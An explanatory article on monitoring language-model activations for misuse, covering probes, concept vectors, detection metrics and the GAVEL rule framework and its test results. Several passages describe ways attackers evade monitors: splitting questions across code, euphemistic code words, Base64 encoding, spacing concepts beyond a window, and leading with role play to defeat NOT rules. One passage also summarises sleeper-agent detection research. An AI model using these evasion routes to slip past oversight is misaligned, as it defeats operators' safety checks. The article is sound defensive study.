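# Activation analysis as a model-agnostic security method for language models

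## What activation monitoring reads inside a language model

Activation monitoring is a way to detect misuse or misbehaviour of a large language model by examining its activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes while it processes text. A large language model is the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It takes in text and continues it, one small piece at a time. Companies that run such models want to notice when a user is seeking help with a cyberattack or a weapon. They can check the words that the user types and the model produces. The activations also carry information about the content of the text, so companies can run a detector on them while the model is in use.

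Security staff would like a "model-agnostic" method, meaning one that works on any model. However, only some parts of a monitoring method carry over to another model. Its parts include the example texts, the written policy and the trained detector, and engineers must rebuild some of these from scratch.

### One token's path through the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. This first vector is the token's embedding. What follows is a stack of layers, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it in a way that has become standard. Every token has a running vector, the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from that vector and adds its result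 back in, in two steps. The first is attention, which brings in information from other tokens. The second is a small network known as an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on one token at a time. For a single layer:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

The residual stream at any depth equals the embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows this by writing out the sum. Information that an early layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, so a detector halfway up the stack can pick up what all the layers below it have added.

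Attention is the only step that moves information between tokens. Each attention step has several heads that run in parallel. Each head computes weights for the current token and every earlier one; the weights are positive and add up to 1. It then takes the weighted sum of vectors derived from those tokens. The attention output is the sum of all the heads' results.

Context changes a token's vector, which matters for security because the same word can appear in harmless and harmful prompts. *Defending Large Language Models Against Attacks With Residual Stream Activation Analysis* (Kawasaki, Davis and Abbas, 2024) gives the example of a harmless prompt from someone who says their pizza yesterday "was the bomb" and asks for a recipe. The token "bomb" starts with the same embedding here as in a request for explosives. A few layers later, attention has added information from "pizza" in the first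 prompt and from the talk of explosives in the second, so the two vectors differ.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a large table of numbers, the unembedding, to get one score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so every step produces new activations.

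### Where an engineer can copy activations

Whoever runs the model can add code that copies a vector at any point in this process. Most monitors use the residual stream. Kawasaki and colleagues copied it after every layer, while *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) used a single layer from the middle of Google's model. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026), which checks activations against written rules, used the attention outputs of several neighbouring layers. Each attention output holds only what one layer has just gathered from the context, rather than the accumulated sum in the residual stream.

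A monitor has to select which activations to read because a model produces so many. Rozenfeld and colleagues put the width of these vectors at roughly 3,000 to 8,000 numbers in models with seven to eight billion parameters (the numbers set by training). A model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 produces about 131,000 numbers per token in the residual stream alone, and a prompt can contain many thousands of tokens.

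Access to a model's internals is the harder limit. Kawasaki and colleagues state that their defence requires "white box" access, which an organisation has if it built the model itself or downloaded an open one. A firm that buys answers from a closed model over the internet receives only text, so it has to rely on the company that runs the model to monitor activations.

### Concept vectors and linear probes

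Suppose an engineer wants to detect threats. She collects texts that contain threats and texts that do not, runs both sets through the model, and copies the activations at one layer. Call the first set of activations A⁺ and the second A⁻. The concept vector is the difference between their averages:

v = mean(A⁺) − mean(A⁻)

The vector v gives the direction in which activations shift, on average, when a concept such as a threat is present. To score a new activation h, an analyst computes the dot product v·h by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products. A high value means that h resembles the threatening examples more than the non-threatening ones.

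The method can work with very little data. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to behave normally until a trigger appeared in the prompt. MacDiarmid and colleagues built a detector from contrasting pairs, such as a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, answered once with yes and once with no. The detector ranked triggered prompts above untriggered ones more than 99% of the time. They explained that the two kinds of prompt lay so far apart in the activations that many directions would have separated them. Ordinary misuse, where no one has planted a trigger, may well be harder to detect.

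A linear probe also computes a weighted sum, but its weights come from training. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, give the usual form, which they apply at every token:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in the activation, b is a constant, and the sigmoid function σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training compares p with labels (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) over many examples and adjusts w and b to reduce the error, leaving the language model unchanged. The monitor raises a flag when p exceeds a chosen threshold. Unlike the concept vector, the probe can learn to give little weight to numbers that vary a lot but don't help tell the classes apart, though it needs more labelled examples.

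Take a toy model whose activations have three numbers, and a probe with w = (2, −1, 0.5), b = −1 and a threshold of 0.8. It scores the token "bomb" in the two prompts from before:

| Prompt | Activation h | w·h + b | Score p | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza recipe | (0.2, 0.9, 0.4) | 0.4 − 0.9 + 0.2 − 1 = −1.3 | 0.21 | no |
| Explosives | (1.5, 0.1, 0.8) | 3.0 − 0.1 + 0.4 − 1 = 2.3 | 0.91 | yes |

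The same toy model shows why a probe trained on one model can't simply be reused on another. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no preferred set of axes, so an engineer could rotate every vector, adjust the surrounding weight tables to match, and get a model that behaves exactly the same. If a second model were identical except that the first two numbers in each activation were swapped, the explosives token would have the activation (0.1, 1.5, 0.8), the weighted sum would drop to −1.9, and the old probe would give a score of 0.13. Real models also differ in width and in what they have learned, so the weights w are specific to one model, but the example texts and training procedure can be reused to train a new probe.

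A monitor usually has to classify a whole prompt, so it must combine the token scores. Averaging is the simplest way, and Kramár and colleagues use it as one of their baselines, but it can dilute a high score from a single token. If nine other tokens in the explosives prompt each have a weighted sum of −1.3, the average over all ten is −0.94, which gives a score of 0.28 and no alarm, even though one token scored 0.91. One of the designs Kramár and colleagues propose takes maximum values over the tokens instead, so that a short harmful passage in a long document still affects the score.

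Barez and colleagues also warn that a probe's high accuracy shows only that an activation contains information that predicts the label. The model may not use that information later on, and the probe may have learned something that merely correlates with the label, such as the frequency of certain words. They accept that an alarm does not need proof that the model uses the information, since its purpose is to detect rather than explain. Reliance on a correlate is a more serious problem for security, because an attacker can change the wording without reducing the harm.

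### Measuring a detector

Any monitor with a threshold can miss harmful cases or flag harmless ones. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful cases it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases it flags. Suppose a monitor gives four harmful prompts the scores 0.95, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.35, and five harmless prompts the scores 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05.

| Threshold | Harmful prompts flagged | TPR | Harmless prompts flagged | FPR |
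|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 2 of 5 | 40% |

No threshold in the table is correct in itself, because a lower one catches more misuse but also disturbs more innocent users. Developers therefore tend to choose an acceptable FPR and measure the resulting TPR. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) chose thresholds at which their probe flagged at most 1% or at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set (data set aside for tuning). In new test data, the 5% threshold flagged 5.44% of harmless sessions, so the rate holds only roughly when the data change. Kramár and colleagues instead minimised a weighted combination of false alarms and missed detections, with more weight on false alarms.

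AUROC summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The four harmful and five harmless scores in the invented example form 20 pairs. The two highest harmful scores exceed all five harmless ones, 0.60 exceeds four and 0.35 exceeds three, so the harmful score is higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.85. AUROC is useful for comparing detectors, but it includes performance at thresholds that no company would use, so Alfano and colleagues also report a partial version that covers only false positive rates up to 10%.

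### Text monitors and activation monitors in a deployed system

A text monitor is a classifier outside the model, often a second language model, that judges the prompt, the answer, or both together. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic report that attackers exploited an earlier system of theirs because it used separate classifiers for prompts and answers. Some attackers scattered a forbidden question over several functions in a piece of computer code and told the model to reassemble it. Others had the model refer to dangerous chemicals as "food flavorings", so that the answer looked innocent to a classifier that had not seen the prompt. The team's replacement, the exchange classifier, checks the answer alongside the prompt, in batches, as the model writes the answer.

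An activation monitor reads the vectors a language model computes from a text, at layers the engineer chooses, rather than the text itself. Attention has already mixed context into these vectors, and the monitor can score each token as soon as the model has processed it. The hope is that once the model has worked out what a disguised question means, the monitor can detect that meaning in the vectors. Experiments are needed to show whether activations give a monitor more information than a good reading of the text would.

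A plainer argument for monitoring activations is cost. Kramár and colleagues note that checking every conversation with a second model of similar ability could double the bill, whereas a probe uses numbers that the first model has to compute anyway. The probe that Alfano and colleagues built at Reflection AI has about 350,000 trainable parameters, while the model it monitors, Beam-501B, has about 501 billion parameters, judging by its name.

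A text monitor is portable because it needs only text. The same monitor can be used with any model, including a closed model that someone else owns. An activation monitor has the access problem described above, and its detector fits only one model.

### Origins of the method

The history begins with image recognition. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained a separate linear classifier on each layer of a network. They compared these "probes" to thermometers, which can take readings in many places without disturbing anything. In ResNet-50, an image network, a probe on the raw input misclassified 99% of the pictures and a probe after the last block misclassified 31%, with an almost steady improvement in between. Alain and Bengio wanted to understand and debug networks, and did not address security.

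In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to safety-related concepts in language models. They ran contrasting examples through a model and extracted the main direction of the differences between the activations, which they called a reading vector. Between 5 and 128 examples were typically enough. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, three Llama 2 chat models averaged 32.3% when answers were scored the standard way. Using a truthfulness vector to choose the answers gave scores between 57% and 61%. The team inferred that the models often represent the right answer internally but give a wrong one, and built a lie detector that scores text token by token. They noted that reading a vector establishes only a correlation, and that causal claims require changing the activations and observing the effect.

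Kawasaki and colleagues, from the security company HiddenLayer and Oregon State University, studied attacks in 2024. For each layer of six open models, they averaged the residual stream over all the tokens in each prompt, then trained a classifier made of decision trees on those averages. On a broad collection of attack prompts and ordinary requests, accuracy was about 99.9% for all six models. When they assigned the labels at random as a check, accuracy fell to chance, as it should.

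Two further results make that number much less impressive. In tests on Llama 2 7B, a classifier that used only the embeddings, before the first layer had run, did just as well on the easier collections, so the wording alone was enough to tell those prompts apart. The classifiers also generalized poorly to an unfamiliar style of attack. When the researchers left out of the training data attacks that try to persuade or threaten the model, the classifiers missed between 72% and 89% of them, depending on the model. The procedure itself worked on six models without trouble, although each model needed its own classifiers.

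All of these detectors define their target through training examples, so changing the policy requires new data and new training. Other computer security tools, such as Snort for network traffic and YARA for files, instead use short written rules that describe the marks of a known threat. Defenders can publish these rules, and any organisation with the same tool can load them to detect the same threats. Rozenfeld and colleagues set out to copy this practice for activations.

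## GAVEL: turning activations into named events and rules

GAVEL (Governance via Activation-based Verification and Extensible Logic) is a framework for monitoring language models. An operator describes misuse in a short logical rule, such as "creating content AND telling someone to click a link", and software checks the model's activations against the rule while the model runs. Shir Rozenfeld, Yisroel Mirsky and two colleagues at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel built GAVEL with Rahul Pankajakshan and Gilad Gressel of Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham in India. They published the work at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and put the code and data online.

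Mirsky also took the idea to Black Hat USA, a large annual security conference in Las Vegas. Rousseau (2026), in *AI Agents Take Center Stage at Black Hat USA 2026*, lists his talk for 5 August under the title "Rules for Neural Traffic: A New Defensive Layer for LLMs". Her preview describes rules that match patterns in the stream of tokens, which would make GAVEL a text monitor and doesn't fit the paper. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals*, which summarizes a report in the trade publication Dark Reading, fits much better. It describes a model-agnostic method that applies standard rules to "activation events". An activation event is the detection of a named concept in a model's activations at a particular token. SC Media adds that GAVEL is still a research project.

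### The case against broad categories

Rozenfeld and colleagues make three complaints about detectors that learn from broad collections of misuse, with labels such as "cybercrime" or "misinformation".

GAVEL mainly criticizes existing detectors for poor precision. Collections of hate speech contain many references to ethnic groups, so a detector can learn to detect the topic along with the hate and then flag a harmless conversation about someone's culture.

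Such detectors are also inflexible. A company may want to enforce its own policy, for instance on the intellectual property of particular firms, and no public dataset will match it. The company then has to settle for the nearest broad category, or build a new dataset, collect thousands of activations and retrain the detector.

The last complaint, that a flag labelled "hate speech" doesn't show which words caused it, is somewhat overstated. The lie detector that Zou and colleagues built in 2023 scored text token by token, and so do the probes at Anthropic, so an analyst can see where the score rises, but not why. A high "cybercrime" score at some word could be a response to malicious code or just to the subject of computers.

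In their conference slides, Rozenfeld and colleagues also complain that everyone in the field works on the same problems in isolation and shares no data on misuse. They argue that written rules about text are too easy to get around. An attacker can rephrase a request or encode it in Base64, which rewrites any data as letters, digits and a few symbols.

GAVEL separates two jobs that a broad detector does at once. A classifier recognises small concepts, and the operator writes rules that forbid certain combinations of them.

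### The vocabulary of cognitive elements

Rozenfeld and colleagues call each small concept a cognitive element, or CE. A CE can be something the model is doing, a manner in which it behaves, an instruction it gives to a person, or a topic. They defined 23 of them:

| Group | Cognitive elements |
|---|---|
| Directives to the user (c1–c7) | buy; click/enter; download/install; go somewhere; grant/approve; provide/give; send/transfer |
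| Tasks (c8–c10) | create content; build trust; SQL query crafting |
| Behaviour (c11–c16) | engage emotionally; threaten; spreading hate speech; masquerade as human; sycophantic; conspiratorial |
| Topics (c17–c23) | taxation; incorrect SQL syntax; electoral politics; personal information; payment tools; LGBTQ+; ethnoracial identity |

Some definitions differ from what their names suggest. "Threaten" covers warnings of legal or tax consequences as well as violence. "Engage emotionally" means romantic or flattering language. "Incorrect SQL syntax" includes conditions such as 1=1, which is valid in SQL, the standard language for querying databases, but is common in attacks on databases because it is true for every record. Anyone who reuses a rule therefore needs to read the definitions it relies on.

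A token can carry zero, one, or several CEs. For example, when a model plays a lonely stranger who asks for a gift card, the same words may involve both "masquerade as human" and "payment tools".

### Making the model represent a concept

To train a detector, an engineer needs activations for each CE. Rozenfeld and colleagues start from an excitation dataset, a set of short texts that express one CE. Their examples for "threaten" include "If you don't come now I will get angry" and "You will regret this unless you pay me". They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write the texts and used 300 for each CE, or 6,900 in total, with 80% for training and the rest for validation.

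The obvious next step is to feed each sentence to the model and copy the activations. When the team tried this, the activations often had only a weak connection to the concept. A model can take in a threatening sentence without the threat having much influence on what it computes next. The team therefore wrapped each sentence in an instruction, adapting an idea from Zou and colleagues:

Think about [name of the CE] while revising the following: [sentence]

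The model then writes its own version of the sentence, and the software records activations from the generated tokens. For a threat, this means the model is producing threatening language, which is closer to what a monitor has to catch in a real scam. Rozenfeld and colleagues compared three ways of collecting activations: feeding in the plain sentence, instructing the model to revise it, and instructing the model to revise it while thinking about the concept. The third method gave the most accurate classification.

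With this method, a classifier could partly learn to detect the concept's name in the instruction, such as the word "threats", because attention brings in information from earlier tokens. That instruction won't be there when a scammer uses the model. The team's later tests used conversations without any such instruction, and the good results indicate that the classifier learned a good deal more than this shortcut.

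### From one token to 57,344 numbers

For each token t, GAVEL takes the attention output a from each of several neighbouring layers and joins the vectors end to end. On Mistral-7B, an open model with 32 layers, the team used layers 13 to 26:

r(t) = [a₁₃(t), a₁₄(t), …, a₂₆(t)]

There are 14 layers in this range and each vector has 4,096 numbers, so the detector's input for one token is

14 × 4,096 = 57,344 numbers.

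One passage in the paper's appendix gives the range of layers as 13 to 27, which would make 61,440 numbers. Joining the layers preserves the differences between them but makes the input much larger than averaging them, a common alternative that would leave only 4,096 numbers.

The team chose both the layers and the type of activation by experiment. They tried four ranges of layers on Mistral-7B, and the middle-to-late range did best. Detectors that used attention outputs caught 95.5% of misuse conversations on average, compared with 82.3% for detectors that used activations from inside the MLP. More than half of that gap comes from a single category, racist content, where the rates were 100% and 31%. Without it, the averages are 95% and about 89%. False positives may be a stronger reason to use attention outputs. On a set of ordinary conversations, the false positive rate was 1% with attention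 outputs and 20.4% with MLP activations.

### The detector

The next component turns the 57,344 numbers into 23 probabilities, one per CE. Rozenfeld and colleagues used a recurrent neural network, a type of network that processes a sequence in order and carries a memory from one step to the next. Theirs has three layers of gated recurrent units (GRUs) with 256 numbers of memory in each layer, and it processes the text in segments of five tokens. In one common form, a GRU updates each number in its memory like this:

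new memory = (1 − z) × old memory + z × candidate

The candidate is computed from the current token and the old memory. The network computes the gate z, a value between 0 and 1, at every token, so it can be trained to keep its memory through an uninformative word and overwrite it at an important one. This lets the detector use a short phrase such as "or you will" instead of judging each token alone. The team says other types of classifier would also fit the framework.

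The detector is multi-label, so its 23 probabilities are independent and don't have to add up to 1. The same token can score 0.9 for "threaten" and 0.8 for "taxation."

During training, every token from the "threaten" dataset has the label 1 for "threaten" and 0 for the other 22 elements. The training procedure penalises each wrong probability p with a formula called binary cross-entropy:

- penalty = −ln(p) if the label is 1
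- penalty = −ln(1 − p) if the label is 0

A predicted probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the label is 1 and 2.30 if the label is 0. Rozenfeld and colleagues label one CE at a time because the 23 CEs form 253 pairs and over eight million combinations of all sizes, and nobody could write examples for each. Separate datasets also let other people add a CE without changing the rest.

But the labels are not quite accurate. "If you don't come now I will get angry" is a threat that also tells someone to go somewhere, which is a CE of its own (c4). "You will regret this unless you pay me" includes a demand for money. Training penalises the detector for recognising these second elements, even though rules depend on finding several elements together. Rozenfeld and colleagues respond that in 54% of the dialogues they examined, at least one token had more than one active CE. This shows that the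 detector can report several elements at once after training on them separately, but not that it reports the right ones.

Every token in the training data also belongs to some CE, so the detector gets no examples of ordinary text. The team considers this an advantage because nobody has to collect harmless conversations for training. But it makes detection depend more on the thresholds, the probabilities above which a CE counts as present. The team set these by comparing true and false positive rates on held-out misuse conversations, 50 for each kind of misuse, and on 20 checked dialogues for each CE. An operator who adds a CE will therefore still need some realistic conversations to set its threshold.

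### From events to an action

When a probability crosses its threshold, the result is an activation event: "threaten", say, at token 212. GAVEL then checks which elements have occurred in a window of the last N tokens. For every element c it stores a single bit:

s(c) = 1 if c crossed its threshold at any token in the window, and 0 otherwise

The 23 bits together are the presence vector. A rule is a formula over these bits that uses AND, OR and NOT, paired with an action. The software evaluates every rule again as new tokens arrive. Written out in words, these are the nine rules in the paper:

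| Misuse | Rule |
|---|---|
| Phishing | create content AND (click/enter OR provide/give OR personal information) |
| SQL injection | SQL query crafting AND incorrect SQL syntax |
| Reinforcing delusions | conspiratorial AND (engage emotionally OR masquerade as human OR sycophantic) |
| Anti-LGBTQ content | create content AND LGBTQ+ AND (threaten OR spreading hate speech) |
| Election propaganda | create content AND electoral politics |
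| Racist content | create content AND ethnoracial identity AND (threaten OR spreading hate speech) |
| Tax authority scam | threaten AND taxation |
| Romance scam | engage emotionally AND (any directive OR payment tools) AND (build trust OR masquerade as human) |
| E-commerce scam | personal information AND payment tools AND any directive |

The rule against racist content shows how combinations can improve precision. A question about the history of an ethnic group sets the topic bit and perhaps "create content", but the rule stays false unless the detector also finds hate speech or a threat. Other rules are much less precise. The election rule, for example, covers anything the model writes about electoral politics, including a neutral explanation of how a voting system works. That may suit a shop that wants its assistant to stay out of politics, but it would be far too broad for a general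 chatbot.

The action can be to stop the model, replace its answer with a prepared one, or steer it by changing its activations to push the output away from the behaviour. The slides also include rules that only send an alert. Rozenfeld and colleagues tested only detection because they consider the actions well-established methods.

Several rules can be true at once. In one example from the slides, a model that poses as the US tax authority sets three elements to 1. Those elements satisfy a rule with the action "stop", and two of them also satisfy a rule with the action "steer". An operator with a large rule set would have to decide which action takes priority.

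### The phishing rule on two emails

Phishing messages trick people into clicking a malicious link or giving away information. The paper expresses the phishing rule in two forms, and they don't agree. The formula is

c8 AND (c2 OR c6 OR c20),

which stands for "create content" together with "click/enter", "provide/give" or "personal information". The readable version has "grant" in the place of c6, although "grant/approve" is c5 in the list of elements. It also writes "personal information" as a directive, while c20 is a topic. The difference matters in practice, because a message that asks the reader to approve remote access to a computer would match "grant" but not necessarily "provide/give". The examples below follow the formula.

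Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write an email from a bank's fraud department to customers. The model's answer might produce the following probabilities, each the highest in that part of the answer. The numbers are invented, and the threshold is 0.5 for every element.

| Part of the answer | c8 create content | c2 click/enter | c6 provide/give | c20 personal information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Here is a draft of the email." | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
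| "We have noticed unusual activity on your account." | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| "Click the link below and confirm your card number." | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

After the first sentence, only the bit for c8 is 1. The part of the rule in brackets is still false, so the rule doesn't fire. The second sentence doesn't change this. In the third, c2 crosses its threshold near the word "Click", which makes the bracketed part true, and the rule fires. If the action is "stop", the user gets an unfinished email without the request for the card number. An analyst can look up the events afterwards and see that the rule fired because the model was creating content that told somebody to click.

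Suppose a web developer asks the same chatbot to write an online shop's password-reset email. The model writes: "To choose a new password, click the link below. If the link has expired, reply with your customer number." This email is content, tells the reader to click, and asks for information. If the detector works as intended, c8, c2 and c6 all become 1 and the rule fires again.

The two emails differ in who sends them and where the link leads, and none of the 23 elements represents either fact. A new element for "impersonating an organisation" wouldn't help much, because the developer's email is also written in a company's name. The monitor would need to detect whether the person asking is authorised to write for that company, and the conversation may not contain that information. An operator could set this rule to trigger an alert instead of a refusal.

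In the paper's tests, the phishing rule raised almost no false alarms on harmless conversations about related subjects. Perhaps few of those conversations contained an email like the developer's. The detector may also have learned something narrower than "click/enter", such as the pushy tone of GPT-4.1's examples. In that case, the event's label would be misleading even though the alarm was useful.

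### A score for a whole rule

A Boolean rule is either true or false, so an operator can't make it slightly more or less sensitive except by changing the thresholds of its elements. Rozenfeld and colleagues also define a continuous score for a rule that joins k elements with AND. It is the geometric mean of their probabilities:

S = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ)^(1/k)

For the tax scam rule, "threaten AND taxation", if both elements have a probability of 0.9, the score is √(0.9 × 0.9) = 0.9. If "taxation" has 0.9 but "threaten" only 0.1, the score is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3. An ordinary average would give the second case, such as a plain question about tax, a misleadingly high score of 0.5. Taking the root keeps the scores of long and short rules comparable, because a product of probabilities shrinks with every added element.

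Rozenfeld and colleagues write that the score drops sharply if any one element is missing, however strong the others are, but this is less true for rules with more than two elements. With two elements at 0.9 and one at 0.1, the score is 0.43. With five at 0.9 and one at 0.1, it is 0.62, which is higher than many thresholds. None of the nine rules needs more than three elements at once, so the problem would appear only in longer rules.

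The formula is also incomplete, because it covers only AND and six of the nine rules contain an OR. One natural extension is to take the highest probability within each OR group first. The bank email then has 0.92 for "create content" and 0.94 for the bracket (the highest of 0.94, 0.77 and 0.85), which gives a score of √(0.92 × 0.94) = 0.93. Another is to treat the three events in the bracket as independent and use the probability that at least one is present, which gives a score of 0.96. Two organisations that share the phishing rule would also need to use the same extension to get comparable scores.

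### What a long window does

In their experiments, Rozenfeld and colleagues usually let the window cover the whole conversation. Some kinds of misuse require a window that long. In a romance scam, the scammer may spend many messages on affection before mentioning money. A 500-token window would no longer include the first affectionate messages when the request came, and an attacker who knew its length could space out the elements of a rule so that they never fell within the same window.

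The drawback is that unrelated events can together trigger a rule. Suppose a user asks a chatbot about the deadline for a tax return and, an hour later in the same conversation, asks for a menacing speech for the villain in her novel. The first request sets "taxation" to 1, the second sets "threaten" to 1, and the rule for tax scams fires. The presence vector records that both elements occurred, but not their order, how far apart they were, or whether the threat had anything to do with tax.

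Detection errors also build up, because nothing resets a bit once it is 1. Suppose the detector wrongly reports a given element in one segment out of 10,000, and that errors are independent. After n segments, the chance that the bit is wrongly set is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

The chance of falsely detecting an element at least once is about 2% in a conversation of 1,000 tokens (200 segments of five) and 63% in one of 50,000 tokens (10,000 segments). A rule that needs two such elements would fire by mistake in 0.04% of the short conversations and 40% of the long ones. These numbers are only an illustration, because real errors cluster around particular subjects, but false alarms will become more common as conversations get longer. The conversations that Rozenfeld and colleagues wrote for their tests had between 7 and 18 exchanges, and a programmer can work with a coding assistant for far longer.

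A long window causes a different problem for rules with NOT. Rules that use only AND and OR can become true as bits switch on, and then they stay true. But an operator might write the rule "threaten AND NOT role playing" to avoid flagging novelists. This rule fires if the threat comes before the role play, but if the role play comes first, it stays false until the conversation ends. An attacker could therefore disable it by opening with a brief role play. The nine rules in the paper avoid this problem because none of them uses NOT.

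Rozenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that shorter windows, or ones that adapt to the conversation, may work better for behaviour that depends on context, and list better windowing as future work. They also expect the rule language to grow to cover changes over time, as the rule languages of network security did. A condition such as "a threat within 100 tokens of a mention of tax" would prevent the false alarm over the novel, but attackers could evade it by placing the two further apart.

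### Can a rule capture a harmful behaviour?

Rozenfeld and colleagues defend true-or-false formulas against the objection that they are too crude for the fuzzy concepts inside a neural network. They argue that having to spell out what is forbidden is a strength, because where safety matters most, people need an exact definition of a violation that others can inspect, which a detector trained on examples doesn't provide. They also answer the objection that any choice of rules is subjective by noting that each operator can choose and edit its own, rather than accept a universal policy hidden in a dataset. They present GAVEL as an extra layer that can run alongside text moderation and other safeguards.

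The defence is convincing for the rules. A regulator can read "threaten AND taxation", disagree with it and propose a change, which is impossible with 350,000 probe weights. But the rule relies on a neural network to decide whether a threat is present, and that network is as opaque as any other. When an alarm is wrong, the record shows the word at which the detector found "threaten", but not why. This weakens the analogy with Snort. A typical Snort rule names a sequence of bytes, so anyone can check by hand whether a packet contains it, and every copy of Snort gives the same answer. Two GAVEL detectors can disagree about the same sentence because each operator trains its own detector on its own model.

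The claim that operators can update a policy without retraining also has a condition attached. It holds for any new combination of existing elements. If a company that uses the phishing rule decides that "download/install" should count as well, it edits one line. A new kind of misuse often needs new elements. For a later experiment on hidden advertising in medical advice, the team wrote this rule:

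healthcare AND (being deceptive OR promoting) AND (build trust OR role playing)

Only "build trust" is among the original 23 elements. The other four needed excitation datasets, new activations and a detector with more outputs. This work should decrease as the vocabulary grows, provided enough people contribute to it.

Deciding how finely to divide the concepts takes judgement. With very narrow elements, a rule against hate speech would have to list every variety of it, but with broad ones the false alarms return. Rozenfeld and colleagues recommend starting from one concrete misuse, such as automating a financial scam over the phone, and avoiding umbrella terms such as "all phone scams". The rule's writer then picks a few elements that a person would recognise in that scam before writing the formula.

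### Writing and sharing rules with GAVEL Studio

To reduce this labour, Rozenfeld and colleagues built a tool in which language models do most of the writing. They released it with an interface, GAVEL Studio, where an operator can manage rules and see which elements are active at each token of a test conversation.

The operator first describes the misuse to a chat agent, which collects details such as what the user and the assistant would typically write, whether the user gives instructions or just talks, and which safety policy the behaviour would break. Two processes then run in parallel. In the first, a language model drafts rules, using existing CEs where it can and proposing new ones where it can't, and a separate judge model checks the draft. The tool then generates an excitation dataset for each new CE, and a judge model checks each dataset. The second process plans variations of the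 misuse and generates whole conversations so that the operator can test the new rules.

This makes a new policy easy to produce, but language models supply both the training examples and the test. If their phishing examples are all emails from banks, the excitation data and the test conversations will have the same gap, and the rule will pass the test despite it. Conversations from real incidents or from someone else's dataset are a better check. When the team ran the tool on samples from three outside collections, it did worst on phishing.

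The rules and excitation datasets are plain text, so operators can share them. In the slides' example, a model owner combines a government standard, community rule sets for phone scams and malicious code, and a private policy for its own assistant. The owner edits the rules, runs the excitation texts through its own model to collect activations, and trains a detector on them.

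## What the tests of GAVEL found

Rozenfeld and colleagues ran most of their tests on Mistral-7B. On average, GAVEL caught 94% of the harmful conversations and flagged fewer than 1% of harmless ones on similar subjects. No other method they tried did as well on both measures. These figures are less reliable than they look, because the same language model wrote the training texts and the test conversations, and because GAVEL raised many more false alarms on ordinary requests to an assistant.

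### The test conversations

The tests cover nine kinds of misuse, one for each rule. For each kind, GPT-4.1 wrote 150 harmful conversations and 500 harmless ones on closely related subjects, and GPT-5 checked them. The harmless conversations for the racism rule, for example, include questions about the history and culture of particular ethnic groups. The similar subjects make this a demanding test of precision, because a detector that recognises only the topic will flag both sets.

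For each kind of harmful conversation, Rozenfeld and colleagues used 50 examples to choose thresholds and the remaining 100 for the test. With 100 examples, a measured true positive rate (TPR) of 95% could reflect a real rate anywhere from about 89% to 98%. A false positive rate (FPR) printed as 0.00 means the detector flagged at most 2 of the 500 harmless conversations. Even if it flagged none, the real FPR could be as high as 0.6%.

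GPT-4.1 wrote both sides of each conversation, so Mistral-7B read the conversations instead of producing them. This is a legitimate way to test a detector because a transformer computes the same activations for a given text whoever wrote it. But the main tests therefore contain no hidden plans, and GAVEL detected only what Mistral-7B had computed from words that a text monitor could also read.

### How GAVEL compared with other methods

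The results below are averages over the nine categories, as Rozenfeld and colleagues presented them at ICLR. Balanced accuracy is the average of the TPR and the share of harmless cases that a detector leaves alone:

balanced accuracy = (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2

| Method | How it works | AUROC | Balanced accuracy | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | rules over concepts in activations | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
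| Activation classifier | one class per kind of misuse | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | text monitor | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| RepBending | model retrained to refuse | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.02 |
| OpenAI Moderator | text monitor | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Circuit Breakers | model retrained to refuse | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| CAST | concept vectors, built for steering | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Perspective (Google) | text monitor for toxic language | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.02 |
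| JBShield | concept vectors for jailbreaks | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.01 |

GAVEL's results vary less between categories than those of most other methods. It caught every anti-LGBTQ conversation and every romance scam in the test, and did worst on tax scams, where it missed 14 of 100.

The AUROC column overstates GAVEL's lead over several of these methods. AUROC compares pairs of scores, and a detector that answers only yes or no produces many ties, each counted as half, so its AUROC equals its balanced accuracy. The two measures are equal or nearly equal for OpenAI's tool and both retrained models, so the team evidently scored them on yes-or-no answers. GAVEL's AUROC comes from its continuous rule scores. Balanced accuracy is therefore the fairer comparison, and GAVEL still leads by that measure.

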